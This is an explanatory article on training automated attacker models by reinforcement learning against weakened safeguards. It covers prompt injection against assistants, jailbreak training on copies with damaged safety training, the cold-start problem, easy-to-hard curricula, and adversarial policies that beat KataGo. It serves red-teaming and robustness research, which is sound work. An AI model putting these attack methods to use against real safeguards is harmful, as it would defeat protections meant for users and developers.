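# Training automated attackers against weakened versions of a safeguard

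## Why attackers are trained on weaker targets

Automated red teaming uses one AI model to search for inputs that make another AI system misbehave. In human red teaming, the older practice, a company has its staff or outside experts attack a product before release, then fixes the weaknesses they find. This works, but OpenAI built *GPT‑Red* (2026), a model that attacks its other models, because human exercises took too long to design and run and yielded too few attacks to train a defence on.

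An attacker is a model that searches for ways to get past a safeguard. A safeguard is whatever stands between a system and a harmful outcome, such as a chat model's trained refusals, its resistance to instructions planted in a web page, or a separate filter, monitor or checker. Developers often train the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and shifts toward whatever earned a reward. The attacker doesn't need to be shown a good attack, but it does need to find one by chance, and against a strong safeguard it may never do so. Some researchers therefore let it practise on a weaker version first, though attacks learned this way may not work on the full-strength safeguard.

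### One round of training

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a large collection of goals, some of them quite harmless, such as getting an assistant to urge daily exercise or to announce that the user has won a car. Take the exercise goal. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about tax forms, and that the attacker controls one paragraph of the page. (Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection: someone plants instructions in material that a model will read while doing a job for somebody else.) One round then goes like this:

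1. The attacker receives the goal and writes the paragraph.
2. The target, here the assistant, reads the page and produces its summary.
3. A judge, usually another language model, receives the summary with a yes-or-no question: does this text urge daily exercise? Yes earns a reward of 1, no earns 0.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters so that paragraphs like the successful ones become more likely.

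The round repeats many thousands of times with different goals and pages, while the target stays the same. Beutel and colleagues use the judge's probability of "yes" as the reward, but a reward of 1 or 0 is also common and is easier to follow.

The basic scheme goes back at least to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which rewarded the attacker for drawing harmful replies from the target. A current version, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge with a written rubric for each goal and three levels of reward: low for output that contains no readable attack, slightly higher for a readable attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds. The middle level teaches the attacker to write in the right format, but not what would get past the target.

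### Learning by comparison within a group

The significance of a reward of 1 depends on the expected reward. The attacker learns little from a success if the target urges exercise whatever the paragraph contains, and much more if the target almost never does. Older algorithms trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project to train a language model for mathematics, replaced that second model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes much less compute. GRPO makes a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. It subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the attempt's advantage. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

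Suppose the attacker writes eight paragraphs for the exercise goal and one of them works. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful paragraph gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Training pushes the attacker strongly toward the successful paragraph and slightly away from the other seven. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The comparison then provides no training signal, even if the judge marked every attempt correctly.

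In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove an exact version of this for rewards of 1 and 0. With k successes among K attempts, the update points from the failed attempts toward the successful ones, and its strength is set by the factor √(k(K − k))/K. For eight attempts, that factor is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one, 0.5 with four, and 0 again with eight. A single success in eight therefore gives an update about two thirds as strong as the maximum. This is a large part of why a very poor attacker can still be worth training if it occasionally succeeds.

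A group of attempts is informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. Uninformative groups are common even in ordinary training on mathematics problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a dataset of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all successes or all failures. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signal vanished in 28% to 45% of training batches, across models of five sizes. Runs with more of this collapse early in training tended to finish with lower accuracy, and the early collapse rate accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy over 245 runs.

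### The chance of a useful group

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^K and all succeed with probability s^K. The chance that the group is informative is what remains:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

For groups of eight the numbers are these.

| Success rate per attempt (s) | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Group is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
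| 0.001 | 99.2% | almost never | 0.8% |
| 0.019 | 85.8% | almost never | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.99 | almost never | 92.3% | 8% |

An attacker that almost always wins gets about as little training signal as one that almost always loses. Once an attacker can reliably beat an easy target, further training against that target teaches it almost nothing.

The second row is a measured rate. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to carry out prompt injection against several of OpenAI's recent models, and used the formula above to explain which targets an attacker can learn from. After training on two weaker models, one attacker succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. Another, trained on only the weaker of the two, succeeded in none of its 1,800 attempts. Yin and colleagues note that this does not prove its success rate is zero. An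 attacker with a true rate of 0.001 on every task would fail all 1,800 attempts about one time in six.

The 14% is probably too high for this attacker, because the formula applies to one task at a time and tasks differ. If the 1.9% success rate had been the same on all 180 tasks, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one success on about 17% of them. The measured figure was 6.1%, or eleven tasks, because the successes were concentrated in a few tasks. Most of the others presumably still gave the attacker nothing to learn from, but eleven tasks were enough to get training started.

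An attacker faces a cold start when every attempt fails, because reinforcement learning then has no success to reinforce. Waiting for successes takes many attempts, each of which queries the target. At a success rate of 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts contains a success to compare with the failures, so each usable comparison takes roughly a thousand queries. Larger groups do not reduce that number. With 64 attempts per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the share of groups containing a success rises from 0.8% to about 6%, but each group takes eight times as many queries.

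Changes to the algorithm have the same difficulty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed ones. This saves effort when mixed groups exist, but in a cold start the sampling would continue without filling the batch. He et al. add invented reward values to a unanimous group so that its advantages are no longer zero, which raised accuracy on mathematics by 4 to 6 percentage points. But if every attempt in the group failed, every real attempt gets the same negative advantage, so the model moves away from everything it tried without learning what would have worked. Other parts of the training objective, such as a bonus for varied output, can also keep the attacker changing during a cold start, but they don't give it any successes to learn from either. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When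 You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several more elaborate remedies on a harmless puzzle about paths in a graph. None produced any successes, but adding easier puzzles of the right kind did.

### Ways of weakening a target

In red teaming, making the task easier usually means making the target easier to beat. The real target is the full-strength safeguard that the attacker is ultimately meant to test, and a weakened target is an easier stand-in for it. A curriculum is a series of training targets ordered from easier to harder, where each stage starts with the attacker produced by the previous one.

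A developer with direct access to a model can partly undo its safety training. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), a method for training attackers against chat models, uses three copies of the target with their safety training damaged to different degrees, and trains the attacker against them in order from weakest to strongest. The stated reason is that reward from the undamaged model is too sparse. The amount of damage has to be chosen carefully. In experiments with a related method, *Auto-RT* (2025), researchers compared six degraded copies of a target and found that the attacker's eventual success depended on which copy they used.

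The developer may also have earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the target saved during training, and can start the attacker on one from before the target became strong. Or the developer can reduce the target's computation. A Go program can consider fewer continuations before it moves, and a language model can reason less before it answers. Reducing reasoning effort does not always weaken the target much. When Yin and colleagues tested one fully trained attacker on GPT-5.6-Terra, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 48.4% of test cases at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high.

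Outside testers rarely have the weights or old checkpoints of a commercial model. They can substitute a smaller or older model, as Yin and colleagues did when they used GPT-5-nano as the first stage in training an attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra. They can also remove a protection or choose a substitute that never had it. RL-Hammer, an earlier attack method that Yin and colleagues compared with their own, trains the attacker on an undefended model and a defended one at the same time.

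These measures preserve very different amounts of the real target. Reducing the target's computation leaves the network itself unchanged. A copy with damaged refusals keeps most of the original's knowledge and habits but differs in exactly the part that the attacker has to get past. A smaller model may respond to quite different attacks, even if the same company trained it. If the missing protection is a separate filter, the attacker can't learn anything about it by training without it, however long the training lasts.

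### Transfer, a useful start, or neither

An attacker that never succeeds against the real target can be trained on a weakened one. The first question is how often it then succeeds against the real target without further training. If it seldom does, the second question is whether it can now learn from training on the real target, which it could not do before.

Direct transfer is an attacker's success against a target it never trained on. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and ASR@10 is the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Yin and colleagues measured direct transfer between two versions of a Meta model. An attacker trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 reached an ASR@1 of 61.9% on that version and 45.4% on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta says resists such attacks better. A tester could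 use that attacker on the new version without retraining it.

An attacker trained on a weaker target can be a useful starting point for training on the real target even if it rarely succeeds there at first. The attacker with the 1.9% success rate was close to worthless as an attack on GPT-5.6-Terra, but its few successes gave the next stage some groups of attempts containing both successes and failures. After training on GPT-5.6-Terra itself, it succeeded in 29.2% of single attempts on the same tasks and 18.3% across the whole benchmark. Measuring only direct transfer would have missed this benefit. The final success rate alone doesn't show that the weak stage helped, since a longer training run might have done as well without it. Checking this requires a control in which the same algorithm trains on the real target from the beginning, and here the control ended at 0.0%.

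Practice can also give neither, as with the attacker that had 1,800 failures. In the exercise case, suppose that the weak assistant follows any firm order it finds in a web page. The attacker will learn to write firm orders because they are rewarded, and a stronger assistant trained against such orders will block every one. A subtler paragraph might have worked on both assistants, but the reward doesn't favour it as long as the crude one succeeds equally often. Reinforcement learning tends to make this worse through mode collapse, in which the attacker narrows to one or a few kinds of attack. Beutel and colleagues describe earlier attackers that gave nearly the same successful attack again and again. If the next target blocks the attack that the attacker has narrowed to, the attacker may start with less variety than it had before any training, and so be less likely to succeed by chance.

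### Mistaking a weak attacker for a strong safeguard

A failed attacker wastes computing time and can also mislead developers, who may take a low success rate in red teaming as evidence that the safeguard is robust. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* notes that finding no failures supports a claim of low risk only on the distribution of cases that the testers tried. After a cold start, that distribution is a poor one. The attacker has had no success to learn from, so its thousands of failed attempts are still roughly the guesses of an untrained model. Yin and colleagues found that training an attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna, a less robust relative of GPT-5.6-Terra, gave an ASR@10 of 0.0%. An attacker with the same starting model, algorithm and training tasks reached 93.8% when trained on a curriculum of targets.

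Researchers have long made this error when publishing defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used stronger attacks to test twelve defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own refusals). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original reports gave success rates near zero for the majority. Google's researchers similarly argue in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that many evaluations use attacks that take no account of the defence, whereas a serious adversary would adjust to it.

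Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to tell a weak attack from a strong defence, at least for image classifiers. The attacks alter an image imperceptibly so that the classifier mislabels it. Zimmermann and colleagues keep nearly all of the defended network but replace its last layer with one that guarantees that a successful alteration exists within the permitted range. They then run the original evaluation's attack on this copy. If the attack fails even there, its failure on the real network is no evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. An attack that succeeds on the copy may still be too weak to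 break the real network.

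## Easy-to-hard training on ordinary tasks

Training an attacker on weaker targets is a form of curriculum learning, in which a learner practises on easier tasks before harder ones. Most evidence about curricula comes from tasks without an opponent, such as puzzles, school mathematics and robot control. Researchers first used curricula in the early 1990s, to teach grammar to neural networks. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues formalised and named the idea in 2009, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025).

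*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates easy-to-hard training with Quick Chess, a series of games for children. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board, the second adds the king, and later ones add pieces and squares until the child is playing full chess. The child can still use the lessons about pawns from the first game in full chess.

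A curriculum can help an agent perform better at the start of the final task, reach a given level of performance sooner, or end at a higher level. Narvekar and colleagues point out that comparisons differ in whether they count the time spent on easier tasks. If that time is left out, a curriculum can look efficient even though it took longer than training on the final task alone.

### Starting near the goal

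Suppose a robot arm has to slide a ring onto a peg and gets a reward only when the ring reaches the bottom. Random movements almost never achieve this, so the robot faces a cold start. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem in simulation by starting the robot next to the goal and gradually moving the start back:

1. Place the robot in a finished position, with the ring at the bottom of the peg. Let it move at random for a short while and record the positions it passes through.
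2. Train the robot to reach the goal from a sample of these positions, plus some useful starts from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.
3. Estimate the success rate from each start. Keep the starts with a rate between 10% and 90%, and drop the rest as too hard or already mastered.
4. Move at random from the starts that remain, which gives new starts a little further from the goal, and repeat.

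The two bounds keep the robot where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. By the formula for informative groups, 57% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both outcomes at either bound. (Florensa and colleagues used an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts in groups, but it needs a mixture of outcomes for much the same reason.)

When starting positions were drawn from the whole area around the goal, the same learning algorithm succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% of the time on a task of turning a key in a lock. Those successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in its final position. Robots trained with the reverse curriculum also succeeded from far away. Without the two bounds, the reverse curriculum learned more slowly but still beat ordinary training.

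The method requires a simulator that can place the robot anywhere, one known finished position, and movements that the robot can undo. An attacker in a cold start has no known finished position, because that would be an attack that already works on the real target. This is one reason to weaken the target instead of moving the start.

### Fading out the easy problems

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, applied curricula to small language models, and Yin and colleagues cite their method, E2H, as a precedent for training attackers in stages. Three of its five sets of problems come with natural difficulty levels. In Blocksworld the model plans how to rearrange blocks, in one, two, four or six moves. In Countdown it combines two to five numbers to reach a target, and MATH is a collection of high-school problems,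 of which the model trained on levels 1 to 4. Every run used GRPO and 12,800 training samples, and the schedules differed in which problems came when:

- The balanced schedule draws from all four levels equally throughout.
- The traditional schedule finishes one level before it starts the next.
- The cosine schedule draws half its problems from the easiest level at first and none from the hardest, then slowly reverses these proportions.
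- The Gaussian schedule spreads its draws over the levels in a bell curve, whose centre moves from the easiest level to the hardest.

In the Gaussian schedule, σ sets the width of the curve and β sets how fast its centre moves. After a fraction t/T of the training, the centre has moved (t/T)^β of the way from the easiest level to the hardest. With β = 0.25, it reaches the second of the four levels after 1.2% of the training, and with β = 0.75, after 23%.

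The results below show the percentage of problems solved by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the hardest level in its training.

| Training | Blocksworld, six moves | Countdown, five numbers | MATH, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hardest level only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Balanced | 21.1 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Traditional | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
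| Gaussian, best of three settings | 32.9 | 41.0 | 48.7 |

Easy problems were essential on Blocksworld, where the untrained model solved almost nothing. When Parashar and colleagues removed the one-move problems from the balanced mixture, success on six-move problems fell from 21.1% to zero. On MATH, the untrained model already had some success at every difficulty level, and the choice of schedule made little difference.

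Spending too long on easy problems hurt performance, however. The cosine schedule used 3,200 problems of each level, as many as the balanced one, and differed only in their order, yet it cut success on four-move Blocksworld problems from 83.3% to 15.5%. After training on the cosine schedule, Llama 3.2 3B, a larger model from another company, solved every one-move problem and none of the others. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns simple patterns that earn reward on easy problems but fail on harder ones. Their remedy is to phase out the easy problems quickly. The slowest of the three Gaussian settings did worst on the hardest level of all three tasks, but it also had the narrowest curve, so speed may not fully explain the result.

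The Gaussian row makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it reports the best of three settings while the other schedules were each run with only one. The setting that did best on Blocksworld scored only 18.9% on Countdown, about the same as the balanced mixture. The curriculum also did not always beat direct training. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 1.0% of six-move problems before training, and training only on six-move problems raised this to 72.4%, compared with 53.3% for the best Gaussian schedule. Llama 3.2 3B also started at 1.0%, but fell to zero after the same direct training. A small initial success rate evidently makes direct training possible but does not guarantee that it works.

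### What the proofs assume

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how large the benefit can be. Suppose a problem needs six steps, with ten options at each step and one correct sequence. A model that chooses at random finds the sequence once in a million attempts. If it first masters the first step, then the first two, and so on, each stage adds one unknown choice, which the model gets right about once in ten attempts. Reaching a first success at all six stages then takes around sixty attempts in total. Mastering a stage takes more than one success, but the number of attempts needed still grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with direct training it grows exponentially.

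A curriculum saves samples only if its stages together need fewer than direct training does. In the example they do, because each stage makes the next much easier. If mastering five steps didn't make the sixth easier to learn, the last stage would need as many samples as direct training, and the earlier stages would be wasted. Bu and colleagues prove their result for reasoning problems with this nested structure, and for a model that initially gives each permitted option about the same probability. Their result also covers a method similar to the reverse curriculum, in which the model completes a correct solution from progressively shorter beginnings.

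Parashar and colleagues' own theorem depends more heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that direct training needs m times as many samples as the final stage of the curriculum, with m greater than 1, and that each earlier stage needs fewer samples than the next by a constant factor, because an easier task tolerates larger errors and is easier to estimate. Their example has three stages, a factor of 1.96 and an m of 1.8. The two earlier stages then need 0.51 and 0.26 times as many samples as the final one, so the whole curriculum needs 1.77 times as many, against 1.8 for direct training. That is under 2% fewer samples, and the difference depends entirely on the value of m. A developer would want to know whether practice on the earlier stages reduces the number of samples the final stage needs, and the theorem doesn't show that it does.

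Parashar and colleagues call curricula 2.5 to 3 times as sample-efficient as training on hard problems alone, because one Gaussian schedule in their experiments used 3,580 hard problems instead of 12,800. This comparison counts only the hard problems, though, and both runs used 12,800 problems in total.

Their guarantee also includes an error term that more training doesn't remove. For every earlier stage, the bound on the final error includes the difference between each action's value in that stage and its value in the final task. This difference is large if the best way to solve the easy task is a poor way to solve the hard one.

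### Order and content

Adding easier problems is a separate change from putting them first, and the clearest negative result is about putting them first. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, 2026) trained six language models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, then tested them on harder problems of the same kind. They compared random order with four schedules, two of which began with the hardest problems, and used the same number of training updates for each. None of the four was consistently better than random order, either in reinforcement learning or in training on worked solutions.

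Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on ten-step arithmetic problems from 5% to 60% with problems in random order and to 63% with the easy-to-hard schedule, although neither run included problems of more than five steps. With 128 test problems per level, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

This result is consistent with the success of curricula in a cold start, because Llama 3.2 1B already solved 39% of the hardest problems in that training set and random order included the easy problems from the beginning. Mordig and colleagues also matched the number of updates but not the amount of computation, which is greater for longer problems, and they note that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing final performance.

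Results from other comparisons of training order are mixed. *SLR* (2025) matched data and token budget and found that easy-to-hard training did slightly better than random or hard-to-easy order on logic problems. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that hard-to-easy order often worked better for weaker models and on harder mathematics. In reinforcement learning for writing code, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that the choice of curriculum could affect training, but not always significantly.

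The choice of easier tasks seems to matter more than their order. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compared a designed sequence of six training environments with random sequences of the same length. With a short training budget, the designed sequence succeeded every time and the random ones succeeded 10% of the time. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised their success rate only to 13%. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), the success of a two-stage curriculum depended on the easy dataset and the size of the model.

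Including hard problems in training can even lower accuracy on hard problems. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on levels 1 to 3 of MATH. It scored 29.0% on level 4, against 12.5% for a model trained on all five levels. The advantage remained when the second model was trained on a random sample of the same size as the easy set.

### Easier sums and weaker safeguards

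A graph puzzle used by Prakash and Buvanesh shows how an easy task can teach the wrong thing. The model has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one branch. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes, and the model never solved it at first. After training only on stars with five branches of five nodes, a model solved about 65% of the hard ones. But a model trained on a mix of two-branch stars and hard ones never solved the hard ones, because it had learned to check two branches and then answer.

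The hard puzzles were in that mixture throughout, but they didn't correct the habit. Presumably every attempt at them failed, so checking two branches got the same reward as checking all ten. When Prakash and Buvanesh also added the five-branch stars, the model learned to solve the hard puzzles.

Easier sums usually train skills that harder ones need. Adding two numbers is part of adding twenty, and sliding the ring down the last centimetre of the peg is part of every longer attempt. The two-branch star is an exception, but choosing better puzzles fixes this.

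Attackers trained against a weakened safeguard may normally learn methods that fail against the stronger one. This is the exception on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, which nobody revises to rule out the methods that pupils discover first. Developers often strengthen a model by training it on attacks that worked against an earlier version, so the stronger model differs from the weaker one most on the attacks that were easiest to find. A new attacker is likely to find those attacks first, and training against the weaker model rewards them in full.

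The firm order from the exercise example is worth almost 1 against the weak assistant and almost 0 against the strong one, so the difference in Parashar and colleagues' bound is close to its maximum.

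## Go programs weakened by earlier checkpoints and less search

Programs that play Go allow a cleaner test of training against weaker targets than most puzzles or language models do, because developers can weaken them in more than one way and by known amounts, and the rules determine the winner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. Their best attacker won most games even when KataGo's settings made it far stronger than any human player, but it lost to a novice on the research team.

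In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. An attacker trained from scratch against the Go program KataGo faces the same problem as in red teaming, because it loses nearly every game at first, although KataGo is not a safeguard in the usual sense, since it doesn't prevent anything harmful.

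### Two ways to weaken KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores possible continuations one position at a time, and each step is called a visit. With a single visit, KataGo plays from the network's move probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate that the latest network plays like a weak professional without search, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

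Reducing KataGo's search visits leaves its network unchanged, but an earlier checkpoint is a different network with its own weaknesses. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training, and checkpoint 505 was the latest when Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments.

During training, the attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. The attacker also searches, with 600 visits per move. Whenever this search reaches a turn that belongs to KataGo, it samples a move from KataGo's network, so the attacker plans against something close to its real opponent. (These simulated replies leave out KataGo's own search, which would cost too much to reproduce.)

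### A trick that one rule removed

The first curriculum trained the attacker against six KataGo checkpoints in turn (127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505), all playing without search. The attacker moved to the next checkpoint once it won more than half its games. Training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. The finished attacker won 99.9% of its games against the latest network playing without search.

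The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo's network rated the game as won, so KataGo passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the rules KataGo trained on, an area that still contains enemy stones counts for neither player, so the attacker won with its single corner.

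Wang and colleagues then added a rule that lets KataGo pass only when every remaining legal move is inside territory it can no longer lose. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The trick was evidently easy to find, since checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to a simple program that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win. An untrained attacker presumably won some games against this checkpoint from the beginning, so there may have been no cold start at that stage.

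### Twenty-eight stages

With the new rule in place, random moves no longer beat checkpoint 127. Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker from scratch and started it much lower:

- Stages 1 to 11 used eleven checkpoints without search, from number 39 to number 505. Checkpoint 39 had trained on about 0.2% as much data as the latest network.
- Stages 12 to 28 used only the latest network, with search rising from 2 visits to 131,072, mostly by doubling.

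The attacker advanced at a win rate of 50% through the stages without search and at 75% from then on.

This attacker learned to place a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them with a closed ring, and then surround the ring from outside and capture it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that information passes round the ring inside the network, which then counts the same empty points several times and rates the ring as very safe.

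The attacker won all 1,048 games against the latest network without search, and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. With the extra rule about passing switched off, the attacker still won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, so the rule wasn't responsible for its success. In 50 games at each higher setting, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits take KataGo more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware.

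Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of the later training added little to its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits, since a version trained with about half that computation already won 94% of those games. The later stages also took a lot of computation per game, most of it for KataGo's search. The attacker trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did.

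### What carried over between checkpoints

The final attack worked well on checkpoint 127 but not on checkpoint 39, the weakest target in the curriculum. The attacks learned on checkpoint 39 early in training had also done poorly against the two stronger networks. The weaker network therefore did not have all the stronger one's weaknesses, or the final attack should have beaten it easily. This contrasts with results from some self-play between language models, where the weaker model's weaknesses did include the stronger one's.

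A Go expert among the researchers studied sample games from throughout the training run, which lasted 545 million steps. The early wins against checkpoint 39 followed no consistent plan. By about 220 million steps, the attacker had learned to draw KataGo into building a large group with few empty points beside it, and to surround that group with stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. This beat checkpoint 127 and the latest network without search, but almost never beat the latest network at 4,096 visits. Ring captures became the main attack at around 270 million steps, but they didn't begin to work reliably against deep search until near 500 million.

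The attacker's win rate against checkpoint 39 started to fall when the attacker adopted the plan with the capturable stones. The expert doubted that checkpoint 39 understood those positions any better. The checkpoint made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the large group. A weak target can therefore resist an attack because of its lack of skill. A developer who kept only the attacks that worked on checkpoint 39 would have discarded the one that beats KataGo at ten million visits.

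The passing attacker showed a similar pattern. For much of its training, it won over 90% of games against both checkpoint 127 and the latest network, but as it adapted to the latest network, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues also compared an attacker trained against checkpoint 127 with one trained against the latest network. Each did better against the network it had trained against, at every level of search tested.

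Checkpoint 39 may still have been a useful place to start. The attacker could have learned there how captures work, which every later attack needed, even though the specific attacks it found there were useless later. The experiments can't separate this from the effect of training for longer.

### What carried over between levels of search

More search doesn't correct the network's misjudgement of rings, but it can let KataGo detect the capture in advance, so the attacker has to set up the capture further ahead. According to the expert, attacks that succeeded at 4,096 visits left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save its stones and the capture, and attacks from the middle of training often left fewer.

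Training against deeper search seems to have lengthened the trap. The average gap was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an older attacker, whose curriculum had stopped at 256 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final attacker against KataGo at ten million visits. Part of this difference could be because KataGo escapes the shorter traps when it searches more, leaving only the longer ones among its losses. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the attacker still won about three quarters of the games.

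The long traps the attacker learned to set also worked when KataGo searched far more than it had in training. They worked at ten million visits, which is 76 times the largest number in the curriculum. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

The passing trick stopped working once KataGo used a little search. That attacker, which trained only on networks without search, won 15% of games at 8 visits. Letting it simulate KataGo's search exactly raised this to 88%, but it won only 8% at 16 visits. So a target with less search is a good stand-in for the full one when search rarely corrects the weakness. When a few visits are enough to expose the mistake, training without search produces an attack that fails once the target searches a little.

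### Other Go programs

The ring attacker also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than any human. It had never trained against either program, and it was at a disadvantage because its search still simulated KataGo's replies.

The attack strategy carried over to other opponents much better than the trained attacker did. A human expert studied the attacker's games, then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without help from a computer. He also won 14 of 15 games against an independent KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

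As in prompt injection, such low rates can be enough to start further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, to test whether the type of network caused the ring weakness. The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. They trained the attacker for another 409 GPU-days, with a curriculum that ran from 1 visit to 2,048. It then won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the new program is slightly stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues also point to *ResTNet* (2024), a hybrid of the two types of network, which was harder to beat with ring positions but still vulnerable.

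### Whether the attackers needed a curriculum

Wang and colleagues say they used a curriculum because a random network would almost always lose to a strong one. They report no run that trained against the latest network at high search from the beginning, so their results don't show that the attacker needed the curriculum.

Losing is less of a problem here than it is for most language-model attackers. KataGo's training method, which the attackers share, trains the network to predict the winner, the opponent's next move, and which player will own each point of the board at the end. The errors on the last two predictions are called auxiliary losses (a loss is the error that training reduces). A lost game still provides correct answers for both, so the attacker can learn about captures and territory before it wins any games. Language-model attackers trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 or 0 don't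 have these extra training signals.

Other experiments suggest that the need for a curriculum depends on how easy the first exploit is to find. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained attackers from random networks against copies of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. In chess, the attacker learned to beat a version trained for 50,000 steps but found no exploit against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. The researchers attributed this to a cold start and proposed giving the attacker a better starting network. The attacker that already beat the 50,000-step version would have been an obvious candidate. The cold-start explanation is plausible, but the stronger versions may also have had fewer weaknesses to find.

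In Go, the same method found an exploit at every level of search tested, though finding one took much longer with more search. The exploit resembled the passing trick because it depended on how computer rules score stones that human players would agree to remove. An easy trick like this apparently made a cold start unlikely, even against a program that used search.

A later version of this work, from 2022, did use a curriculum, but varied only the target's search. Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. An attack on a strong Go program can therefore succeed without a series of older checkpoints. But the two projects attacked different programs, so the difference in win rates is only weak evidence of which curriculum is better.

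### Targets trained to resist the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions from ring attacks in progress to start 0.08% of its training games. Five months later, the ring attacker won 5.9% of games against the new network without search and none of 400 games against it with search.

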